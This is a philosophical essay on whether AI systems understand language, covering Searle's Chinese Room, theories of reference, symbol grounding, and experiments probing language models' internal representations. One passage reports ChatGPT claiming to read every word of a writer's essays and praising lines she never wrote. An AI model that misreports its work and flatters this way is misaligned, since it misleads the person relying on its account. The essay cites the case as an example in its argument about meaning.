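Searle thought the reply conceded that thinking is not just a matter of handling formal symbols, because cameras and limbs add causal relations with the outside world. He also denied that these additions would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his answer with a ticker tape in the room that prints binary digits from a video camera. A longer rule book tells the person how to use the digits along with the Chinese characters, but the person doesn't know where the digits come from. In Searle's own version, some of the symbols that the person hands out also drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. The person has more work to do but still does not know what any character means.

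This is right about the person, but it tells us less about the robot. Suppose a visitor asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it says it sees its old friend Shakey. If the visitor phones the person inside and asks the same question in English, the person will complain about seeing the same four walls and endless instruction books. If the robot destroys much of Tokyo, the person isn't to blame, because they were only following rules and had no idea it was happening. The encyclopedia treats such cases as evidence that there are two different respondents. The cases do suggest that the person is the wrong one to ask, but they don't show that the robot sees or means anything, since a robot that understood nothing could give the same answers.

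Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply but thought that the argument failed against robots. A person can carry out any step of a program by hand, but turning light into signals is not a step of a program. If the person just receives the camera's digits, they do only part of the robot's work, and we can't draw conclusions about the rest from their ignorance. If they also do the camera's job, they have to look at the hamburger, and then they see it. Harnad's "periscope" therefore works only for a system that is purely a program. This is a good reason to treat the robot differently from the room, but not to think that the robot understands.

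In *The Mechanical Mind*, the philosopher Tim Crane found it plausible that a person who had memorised the rules and then began to act among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant, for instance by saying a certain word at a counter and receiving a hamburger. This undermines Searle's picture of a person who wanders outdoors, conversing in Chinese and learning nothing. It does not refute his conclusion, because the person would learn by watching what people did, not by running the program, and would start with a human mind that already knew about hamburgers. Crane accepted that the room alone cannot understand Chinese. He thought meaning might arise if the outside world could affect the room, but said this concedes that thinking is not simply symbol manipulation.

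### Fodor's two objections

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, granted in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not by itself enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle was wrong about robots. He argued that a computer might have beliefs about the world if its symbols had the right causal connections to things, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not the right kind. In Fodor's view, Searle had shown that one connection fails and had inferred from this that every connection would.

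A person in the middle can affect whether someone sees a thing, and perhaps also whether they refer to it. Someone who looks at a hamburger through a window sees it. If a friend looks instead and describes it over the phone, the hamburger still causes the listener's belief, but the listener does not see it.

Fodor was right that one bad causal link does not discredit all the others, but nobody knew which links would supply reference. Blaming the person is also awkward, because the person performs the same steps on the digits as a processor would. If a chip in that position preserves the symbols' connection to hamburgers and a person breaks it, then whether the symbols refer depends on what carries out the steps as well as on the program and the cameras.

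In "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991), Fodor distanced himself from his earlier robot reply and proposed a stricter account of what it is to run a program. Each symbol must directly cause its effect, with nobody in between. On this account the person in the room is not running what a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so the room has no bearing on whether a close enough match to that brain would be sufficient for speaking Chinese. Searle replied that of all the "zillions" of criticisms, this one was "perhaps the most desperate". He said Fodor claimed, without argument, that the man is not carrying out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out.

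Searle's complaint is fair, but limited. Hayes had made a similar claim about the person and faced the same demand to explain what is missing. The change also weakened Fodor's position, because his first objection assumed only that some causal links are better than others, while his second depends on a definition that few people in computing would recognise.

### What the reply gives up

Proponents of the robot reply concede that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, so the reply fails as a defence of strong AI. But they deny that computers therefore cannot understand, because a computer in a robot does more than handle symbols. Searle did not officially conclude that computers cannot understand either, since he allowed that machines can think, but he came close when he said that sensors supply only more syntax.

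Georges Rey proposed in 1986 to combine the robot reply with the systems reply. He observed that a sealed room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who senses the world and acts in it. Searle had already considered a fuller combination, a robot whose computer simulates a brain and whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's. He agreed that it would be reasonable to credit this robot with understanding, but only until we learned that its computer manipulated symbols by their shapes. Perhaps we would stop then, but whether we *should* depends on whether symbols with such connections to the world are about anything, and we cannot tell that just from knowing that a program is involved.

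Machines of roughly this kind now exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" for systems that may also process images and commands to tools, and describes agents that act, observe the effects and adapt what they do next. An image still reaches such a model as a list of numbers, so Searle would have repeated his answer about the ticker tape.

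### How a word reaches its object

The robot reply relies on a causal theory of reference, on which a word stands for something because of how its use came about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) explain the idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with cases from Saul Kripke and Putnam. In Kripke's picture, someone first gives a thing a name, others pick the name up from them, and a chain of uses connects that first naming to the present. Later speakers can refer to the thing even if most of what they believe about it is false.

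Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, an English speaker and their counterpart on Twin Earth would have believed the same things about what they called "water", but each speaker's word referred to the liquid on their own planet. Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they are wrong, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. They rely on experts to know the difference.

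These cases weaken Searle's answer to the robot reply. He asked whether the person could find out what the characters stood for, but someone can use a word that refers to beeches without being able to pick one out. The person's ignorance shows that they do not understand Chinese, but not that the robot's symbols fail to refer. A causal link could also determine which of the interpretations that swapped the man and the hamburger is correct, if burnt hamburgers and not angry men made the robot produce its symbol for "burnt". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle resisted this approach and continued to treat meaning as subjective and linked to consciousness.

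Causal theories also have trouble saying which of a symbol's many causes it refers to. A robot's hamburger symbol might respond to a hamburger, a bean burger, a photograph of either, or the pattern of light they all cast on the lens. If the symbol stood for everything that caused it, the robot could never misapply it. Fodor later answered, roughly, that photographs trigger the symbol only because hamburgers do, while hamburgers would still trigger it if photographs did not. This would separate mistakes from correct uses, but it is hard to say what makes one connection depend on the other without assuming that the symbol already means "hamburger".

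In 1981, Putnam described a brain in a vat, cut off from the world, whose neurons exchange signals with a computer that generates a virtual world. He concluded that the brain might think in something that sounded like English, but its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains and vats, so it could not even wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. This should trouble Searle as much as his opponents. The brain has living neurons and presumably has experiences, yet on Putnam's view its thoughts are not about real hamburgers. If so, the causal powers of a brain are not sufficient for that kind of intentionality either, and Searle's first proposition needs to mention the brain's surroundings.

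### The dictionary that explains Chinese in Chinese

Harnad gave the difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese would look up one string of characters, find another, and go round in circles. An adult might eventually work out the meanings by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world, as scholars have done with lost scripts. Someone learning a first language from the dictionary couldn't do this, and Harnad thought that a program which only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

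His solution was to tie some symbols to the ability to sort things by how they look, sound or feel. The other symbols can then get their meaning from these. A system that can pick out horses and stripes could be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes and then recognise the first zebra it saw. So grounding does not require contact with everything one can talk about. Researchers in developmental robotics have worked on something similar, with robots that look at an object from several angles while someone tells them its name.

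Harnad took this to count against purely symbolic theories of the mind, including Fodor's. But he did not think grounding was all there is to understanding. In 2012 he argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. That argument relies on a claim about consciousness that the dictionary example does not support.

### Is text a connection?

The learner with the dictionary sees only shapes, but whoever wrote the entry for "horse" had probably seen a horse, and the shapes are on the page partly because of that. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model, which learns to continue passages of text, may be connected to the world in the same indirect way.

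They ask us to suppose that ants in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail says nothing about anyone. A student called Luke, who has just read the same claim in a one-sentence article and knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved the theorem. He has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him fits Gödel better. So what separates Luke from the ants cannot be experience or knowledge. Their argument then runs as follows:

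1. A word can refer to a thing although its user has had no experience of the thing and no true beliefs of substance about it.
2. What makes it refer is that the user belongs to a community whose use of the word goes back to the thing.
3. A language model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind.
4. So if the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its words refer, even though it has only ever received text.

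Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to show that the condition in the last line holds. They think models look more like Luke than like ants, because models interact in ordinary linguistic ways. But their main point is that a lack of contact with the world is no objection. They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to exchange messages fluently, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

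Putnam had already described a machine like this in the same book as the vat. It converses convincingly about apples but has neither sense organs nor limbs. He admitted that its makers had seen apples, but thought this connection much too weak for reference, because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if they all disappeared. That test is reasonable for "apple" but too strict for names. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, even though nobody's use of the name responds to whether he still exists. Putnam could answer that people who talk about Aristotle also use other words in ways that do respond to what they see, as Harnad's account requires. Izzy is a harder case for him, because none of Izzy's words for things outside the chamber are used that way.

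### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

To support their first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a speaker called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, what "bat" meant on this occasion depended on her intention, not on the most natural reading. They generalise that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages,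 so something about its producer has to settle which language is in use. The intentions need not be explicit, since a child who could not define "meaning" can still have them.

Both sides accept that a name can refer to someone its user knows nothing about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add Kripke's condition that the user must intend to keep the reference they received. For example, someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen find a weaker version of this condition plausible, which requires only an implicit intention to follow the community's use, and they leave open whether models can meet it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a language model can have implicit intentions, and whether a general intention to speak as others do is enough or each ambiguous word needs an intention of its own.

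Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the first question by looking at how models work. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens and gives each token a number, which the model turns into a list of values called a vector. They claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the cricket bat, so nothing inside the model could determine which is meant. This is true only of the first step. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that today's models then compare each word with those around it, and so represent "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model could therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat. That removes one obstacle, but a state that reflects the surrounding words is not yet an intention to talk about an animal.

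They also argue that the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language. This argument proves too much, because it applies to brains as well. A neuron in the visual system receives pulses much like those in any other neuron, and nothing in the pulses indicates that they come from an eye. If people's thoughts are still about things, it must be because of how the whole system works or what it is connected to.

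Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has English grammar but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same numbers and print the same words. They use this case against the philosophers Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a model's output to a photocopy that inherits the meaning of the original. But the case shouldn't trouble a causal theorist, because Twin Earth is already an example of matching inner states with different referents.

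Others reject the first premise. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that meaning is "a low bar", since social conventions can make words meaningful without any mind behind them. They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT printed that it was reading every word, and praised lines that she had never written. Anyone who calls these statements fabrications is treating them as meaningful, since nonsense cannot be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text, and that the statements are false only under this pretence.

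Stone and Stojnić have the simpler account, since an automated announcement that a train leaves at 10.15 seems plainly true or false even though nobody intended that particular sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the designers intended sentences of that form to give departure times, but it is less clear that anyone at an AI company intended anything about Peano.

Searle could accept Stone and Stojnić's conclusion, however, since he allowed that the slips leaving the room had derived intentionality. Stone and Stojnić, like Mandelkern and Linzen, distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers to anything by them, and address only the first question. A history of use may explain how a word on a page refers to Peano. To show that the model understands the word, one would also have to show that it uses the word as Luke does and does not merely pass it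 on.

### A body with something at stake

On a more demanding view, neither cameras nor text would be enough, because meaning depends on having a living body to which things matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the broader idea that minds depend on bodies and surroundings has gained many supporters since the 1990s. In a 2007 textbook, Carter took the Chinese Room to show that semantics cannot develop without embodied experience.

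An argument for the view starts from a gap in causal theories. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye remark, causal relations are everywhere, but most effects do not represent their causes. A footprint, for example, is caused by a foot but cannot be mistaken about anything. A state can be *about* something only if it can get that thing wrong, and it is hard to say what getting it wrong could amount to in a system for which nothing can go badly. It is easy to say for an animal, which may die if it takes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one. A camera that mislabels the mushroom has failed only by its users' standards, so its aboutness looks derived, like that of written words.

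The argument makes a good case that meaning requires something to be at stake for the system, but a weaker case that it requires life. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke suggested in 2016 that a robot with layered systems for regulating its own body might have a basis for emotion and meaning. Anyone who thinks life is required has to explain why keeping a battery charged could not matter to a robot as eating matters to an animal. One answer is that nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, holds that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If meaning requires feeling, his view would count against the robot, but causal theorists reject that link between meaning and consciousness.

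Having something at stake also does not settle what a word refers to. A thirsty person on Earth and one on Twin Earth have the same need, but their words for what they want refer to different liquids. And people can refer to Peano without having any bodily stake in him. At most, the argument could show that a creature must have a body and needs of its own before *any* of its words can mean something to it, and that most of its words can then get their reference from other people. Izzy would meet this condition, since he is alive and wants to get out of his chamber, but a language model with the same screen and messages would not, however much more text it received.

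## What language models show about learning meaning from text

Izzy is imaginary, but researchers can examine language models trained only on text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no such model could learn what the text means. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon against an angry bear. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

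Bender later made a similar point by imagining a reader who knows no Thai and has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but no access to books with pictures or text in any other language. In her view, the reader might learn which words tend to go together, but not what they mean.

Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, presents both stories as reformulations of the Chinese Room, but they are about something slightly different. Searle's person follows rules that somebody else wrote, whereas the octopus and the reader have to learn from examples. Searle could therefore be right that running the resulting program is not enough for understanding even if Bender and Koller are wrong about what one can learn from text. Their argument also leaves open whether a program that had learned from pictures as well could understand, so it could be right even if Searle is wrong.

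The octopus overhears only two people, whereas a language model trains on an enormous amount of writing that often mentions bears, sticks and improvised weapons. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about all three. Readers who are sure that the octopus would be helpless may be picturing a small sample of text, just as Searle's readers may picture a small program. But good advice does not refute Bender, Koller and Searle, who all deny that the adviser attaches any meaning to what it says.

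In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models just memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between symbols, or develop an internal model of whatever produced the symbols. If a learner given only the form of text can learn only patterns in that form, we would not expect anything inside it to correspond to the things the text is about.

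### Learning to predict gibberish

A language model starts as a network whose parameters are random numbers. Training then repeats four steps a vast number of times:

1. The network receives a passage as a series of numbered tokens.
2. It calculates a probability for each token that could come next.
3. Software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next.
4. A procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change to each parameter would have affected the result. The software then adjusts the parameters so that the right token becomes slightly more probable.

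In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright compared training a language model to natural selection, because the process keeps the changes that improve the predictions. Backpropagation, however, makes the changes much better than random. Wright described the input as "gibberish symbols", since nobody tells the network what the words mean. The network's position is close to that of Searle's person with the squiggles, except that training also produces the rule book.

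A network at this stage can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Lupyan (2025) observes in *Large language models have learned to use language* that the public took no interest in GPT-3 until OpenAI trained it further and released the result as ChatGPT. This extra training often uses people's ratings of the model's answers, and many recent models also train on images. A modern chatbot has therefore learned from more than form alone. Small networks allow cleaner tests of learning from form, because researchers can control everything the network receives.

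### Reading a network's state and changing it

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to infer a fact from these numbers, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations must contain information about that fact.

However, the network may not use that information. A fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in a car, but moving the needle doesn't change how the engine runs. To test whether the network uses an internal state, researchers intervene by changing the activations while the network is running, then see whether the output changes to match. If it does, that is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the state affects what the network does.

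### A board the network never saw

Li and colleagues used both methods on a network they had trained on the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

The training data were lists of moves from 20 million games, in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. Each list was like a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for every square except the four that are filled at the start. The network received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares were neighbours. Its only task was to predict the next legal move.

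After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. To check that the network had not just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then used the probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which could only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. More flexible probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. A flexible probe might do some of the computation itself, by reconstructing the board from traces of the moves, so they also trained probes on a network with random parameters. These were wrong about 26% of the time, so the difference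 must come from what the trained network had learned.

For the intervention, the researchers altered the network's activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, for instance black instead of white. This changes which moves are legal. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. The researchers also tried 1,000 positions that can never arise in a legal game, so the network could not have met them in training. The average there fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network's internal state for the board therefore affects its predictions, as the float in the cistern affects the valve.

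Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and reported that simple probes succeed after all if the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", the labels the first researchers had used. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

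This is good evidence against the view that training on sequences of symbols can yield only surface statistics. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. A corner square is little more than a position with certain relations to other positions, so a network that has learned those relations has learned most of what there is to know about it. A network that learned only how a hamburger relates to other items on a menu would miss much of what there is to know about hamburgers.

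Even in Othello, the relations do not determine which square is which. Suppose you turn the board halfway round, so that A1 swaps places with H8, C5 with F4, and so on. The four starting discs look the same as before, and every legal game becomes another legal game. A complete collection of games would therefore be exactly the same if the squares' names had been swapped in this way. A network could not learn from such games which corner "A1" refers to, however long it trained, and no probe or intervention could find the answer in its activations. People at a table can point at the board to show which corner they mean. Here the problem from the example of the man and the hamburger arises in a real system.

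### The same states for English and Chinese

Researchers have found comparable structure in models trained on ordinary language. Li and colleagues mention a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, by Mostafa Abdou and others. BERT had learned about colours only from text, but the geometry of its states for colour words resembled the three-dimensional space that scientists use to describe how colours relate.

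In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how one of these models completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the model's internal states depended on the language, but those associated with smallness and with being an opposite were largely the same in all three. When the researchers replaced the state for "opposite" with one for "synonym", the model produced a word like "little" in the language of the question.

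Searle could contrast the person's English with their Chinese because they had learned English in the ordinary way and Chinese only as a set of rules. A language model learns both languages in the same way and uses some of the same internal states for both, so it would be odd to say that it understands one and not the other. Searle would say it understands neither. He could also point out that a state shared by the words for "small" in three languages does not necessarily refer to small things.

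### Translating without a dictionary

Researchers can test more directly how far structure narrows down what symbols stand for. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to words, passages or images so that similar things get similar numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space. If two models arrange their points in the same shape, researchers should be able to line up the shapes and translate from one model to the other without knowing what any of the points represent.

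This has worked for human languages. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained word embeddings separately on different languages and found that rotating one language's points brought them roughly into line with another's. They could find the rotation without any translated word pairs, and used it to translate words and then sentences.

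So the reader's task in the Thai library may not be as hopeless as some people think. With enough patience, or a computer, the reader might translate Thai into English by comparing patterns in the two languages. But like Harnad's Chinese dictionary, this would help only someone who already knew what the words of a first language refer to.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the method to whole passages of text. They chose pairs of language models, some of which encoded text so differently that comparing their embeddings directly was no better than guessing. They then trained a translator on a million embeddings from each model. The two sets came from different texts, so the translator never had the same passage in both forms. It had to meet several demands:

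- Its output had to be indistinguishable from the other model's real embeddings.
- Translating an embedding there and back had to return something close to the original.
- Passages that were close together before translation had to be close together afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192, checking whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the others. For models with different underlying designs, this was true 82% to 100% of the time, whereas the simpler methods they tried almost never succeeded. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data, rising from about 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models to 81% with 50,000.

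Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues took these figures from the best of several attempts. The translators did much worse on medical records, which were unlike the encyclopedia text they had trained on. On those records, success ranged from 1% to 60% for models of different designs.

The experiment shows that different networks can extract much the same structure from text, and that a large enough sample of this structure leaves little doubt about which points correspond. This fits Lewis's idea that a rich system of symbols may have few reasonable interpretations. But the translation is between two encodings of text, so if one model's word for "hamburger" referred to angry men, a perfect translation into the other model would preserve the mistake.

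### Matching words to pictures

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match words to pictures without any examples of correct pairs. They used ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. For each category, they averaged an image model's embeddings of many pictures, and separately averaged a language model's embeddings of several phrases containing the category's name. They then measured the distance between every two categories, once for the pictures and once for the words.

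Schnaus and colleagues then looked for the pairing of names and categories that made the two sets of distances agree best. In both models, for instance, cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes, so pairing the name "cat" with the pictures of aeroplanes would fit badly. With DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without captions, the categories matched the right names 80% of the time on one collection of pictures and 100% on another. A random pairing would be right 10% of the time.

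This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the permutation argument on real data. The swapped interpretation was as good as the intended one when there were only two objects, but with ten categories and realistic measures of similarity, the intended interpretation was sometimes the best of more than three million.

Still, the experiment doesn't refute Putnam, because it assumes that the correct interpretation pairs similar words with things that look similar. Putnam could ask what makes this the correct way to interpret a language, and the relations among the words don't determine the answer. Lewis would say that natural similarities in the world determine it.

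The experiment also needed pictures. A model that has received only text has no pictures to match with its words, however well the two would correspond. Searle gives the person in the room no photographs, but the result suggests that the person might be able to work out which characters mean "hamburger" if given a computer, an album of unlabelled photographs and a measure of how closely the program relates each character to the others.

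The method's scope is disputed. When Schnaus and colleagues tested larger sets, they used the correct pairings to choose categories whose words and pictures lined up well. Even then, accuracy fell as the number of categories grew, although some sets of up to about forty gave good matches. They noted that an abstract idea such as freedom of speech may have no counterpart in pictures.

Some of the agreement between image and language models may come from similarities already present in the texts and pictures, rather than from learning. In a preliminary test, Schnaus and colleagues found that the two models agreed less after they shuffled the correct pairs of texts and pictures, but that the same was true of networks with random parameters. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) therefore compares trained models with untrained ones. It also compares pairs of one image model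 and one language model with pairs of two image models or two language models.

A more serious challenge came from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a response to the Platonic representation hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. They tested this on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten most similar pictures and the ten most similar captions, and counted how many pairs appeared on both lists.

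Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with far more data, and the average overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million. They attribute the higher overlap in small collections to the lack of alternatives. If a picture shows a car, the nearest picture and the nearest caption may both be of the only other car in the collection. In a huge collection, the image model might reasonably select a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Stronger language models and more detailed captions did not remove the difference.

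The models still agreed to some extent despite the fall from 13.5% to 0.8%. Looking for ten neighbours among 15 million items is a much stricter test than looking among 1,024, and when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the agreement stayed stable. They concluded that text and images share a coarse structure of broad categories but not a fine one. On this evidence, structure alone might be enough to distinguish the word for "hamburger" from the word for "aeroplane", but perhaps not from the word for "cheeseburger".

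*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* offers a theoretical reason for the partial agreement. It proves that two models trained separately on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the data reflect the same world and training links examples that reflect the same states of that world. Ordinary training on text and images only partly meets these conditions.

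A few labelled examples can make up for some of what is missing. In *SOTAlign*, Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) used a small number of captioned pictures to roughly match an image model to a language model, then refined the match with large amounts of unpaired text and pictures. This resembles Harnad's proposal to ground some symbols directly and the rest through them. If the results hold up, quite a small number of direct connections may be enough, although at least the finer distinctions require some.

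### Correct definitions and wrong answers

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most awkward results for those who credit language models with understanding. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme. When asked about this, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

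Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked only at concepts that a model had defined correctly, and gave it three tasks:

- Deciding whether something was an example of the concept. A little over a quarter of the answers were wrong, on a task where guessing would get half of them wrong.
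- Producing a new example that met certain conditions. The models failed 40% of the time.
- Editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models again failed 40% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the mistake with a few well-chosen questions. Nobody with a typical human misunderstanding could pass a good exam. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, passing the same exam may show very little about whether it understands. The researchers call this apparent understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

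The argument is persuasive about exams, but the comparison with people probably overestimates how well people apply concepts they can define. Mancoridis and colleagues take a clear definition to be good evidence that a person can apply a concept, but plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then fail to recognise a case of it. It would be useful to know how people who had given correct definitions performed on the same tasks. The rhyme example is stronger evidence of a difference between models and people, since few people would explain the scheme, break it in the next line and then recognise the error.

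Keyon Vafa, one of those researchers, also led a 2025 study of a network trained on the orbits of simulated planets. The network learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately. If it had discovered Newton's law of gravity to do this, it should have been easy to adapt to calculating the forces on the planets. But after further training, the forces it produced did not follow Newton's law or any other sensible law, so its good predictions had not required the theory a physicist would use to explain them.

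This is a warning against inferring too much from the Othello results. A network may learn some of the structure behind its data and miss the rest, so researchers have to check each case. But lacking the theory that explains something doesn't rule out thinking about it. Kepler was clearly thinking about planets when he predicted their positions, decades before Newton explained the force that moves them.

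All seven models in the potemkin study date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models do better on many other tests, but it is still unclear how often they define a concept correctly and then misapply it. This matters little to Searle's argument, because he denied that even faultless answers show understanding. Mistakes are evidence that a particular model does not understand a particular concept. Someone who relies on them to defend Searle's general conclusion would have to give it up if the mistakes stopped.

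### A Turing test with a pass

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a language model had passed a version of Turing's test. Each judge exchanged written messages with a person and a computer program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, the judges chose it 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

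This five-minute test was not the long, searching examination that Penrose had in mind. Gvoždiak also notes that language models still behave quite differently from people in more tightly controlled experiments, such as debating games. But passing even a much harder test would not count against Searle, because his thought experiment assumes that the room passes.

The result does not help Searle's critics much either, because we cannot tell from a pass whether passing the test is enough for understanding. ELIZA's score shows that people sometimes see a mind in a very simple program.

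Lupyan would resist this conclusion. He thinks that using a language is what counts in knowing it, and that a five-year-old is a competent speaker despite being unable to diagram a sentence. He finds it insulting to suppose that the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week cannot tell competent language from parroting. He is right that models do not have to satisfy a particular theory of grammar to count as using language. The number of users is weaker evidence, since people may use a tool for its helpful answers without having any opinion on whether it understands. Searle could also agree that the person in the room uses Chinese competently, in the sense that the answers are useful to the people outside.

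### Who supplies the interpretation?

Searle would very likely have given a similar answer to the experiments on what happens inside a model. The researchers knew the rules of Othello and trained their probes with the board in mind. In his view, they would be interpreting numbers as squares and discs, just as Chinese readers interpret the slips that leave the room, so the activations would have derived intentionality at most.

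Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends a related view on different grounds. On this account, making a claim means taking a position among people who can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold the speaker responsible. Language models do not take such a position, so the meaning of their output depends entirely on its readers, however capable the models become. Fenoglio accepts that no evidence about a model's behaviour or internal states could show otherwise, so the Othello experiments can neither refute the view nor support it. According to Gvoždiak, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann also starts from social norms but is more favourable to language models. He argues that a community's norms for using words leave traces in its texts, and that a model can in principle learn the norms from those texts.

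The reply to Searle is that the structure affects what the network does, whether or not anyone interprets it. When Li and colleagues changed the network's internal state for a single square, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Observers also can't find whatever structure they like in the network. The first researchers looked for black and white discs with simple probes and did badly, because the network represented the board in another way.

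This also separates the network from Searle's wall, because an intervention tests what a system would have done in a different state. Someone could pair the molecules in a wall with the squares of an Othello board, but moving a few molecules would not make the wall produce moves that suit the altered position.

Fenoglio describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted the internal state for a known concept into a running model and checked whether the model's reports about its own state changed accordingly. They sometimes did, but so unreliably that Lindsey described the ability as limited and dependent on context. Fenoglio regards this as only a causal connection between a state and a report. That seems fair, but the same could be said of a person who reports a headache, so it does not show that the model is missing something.

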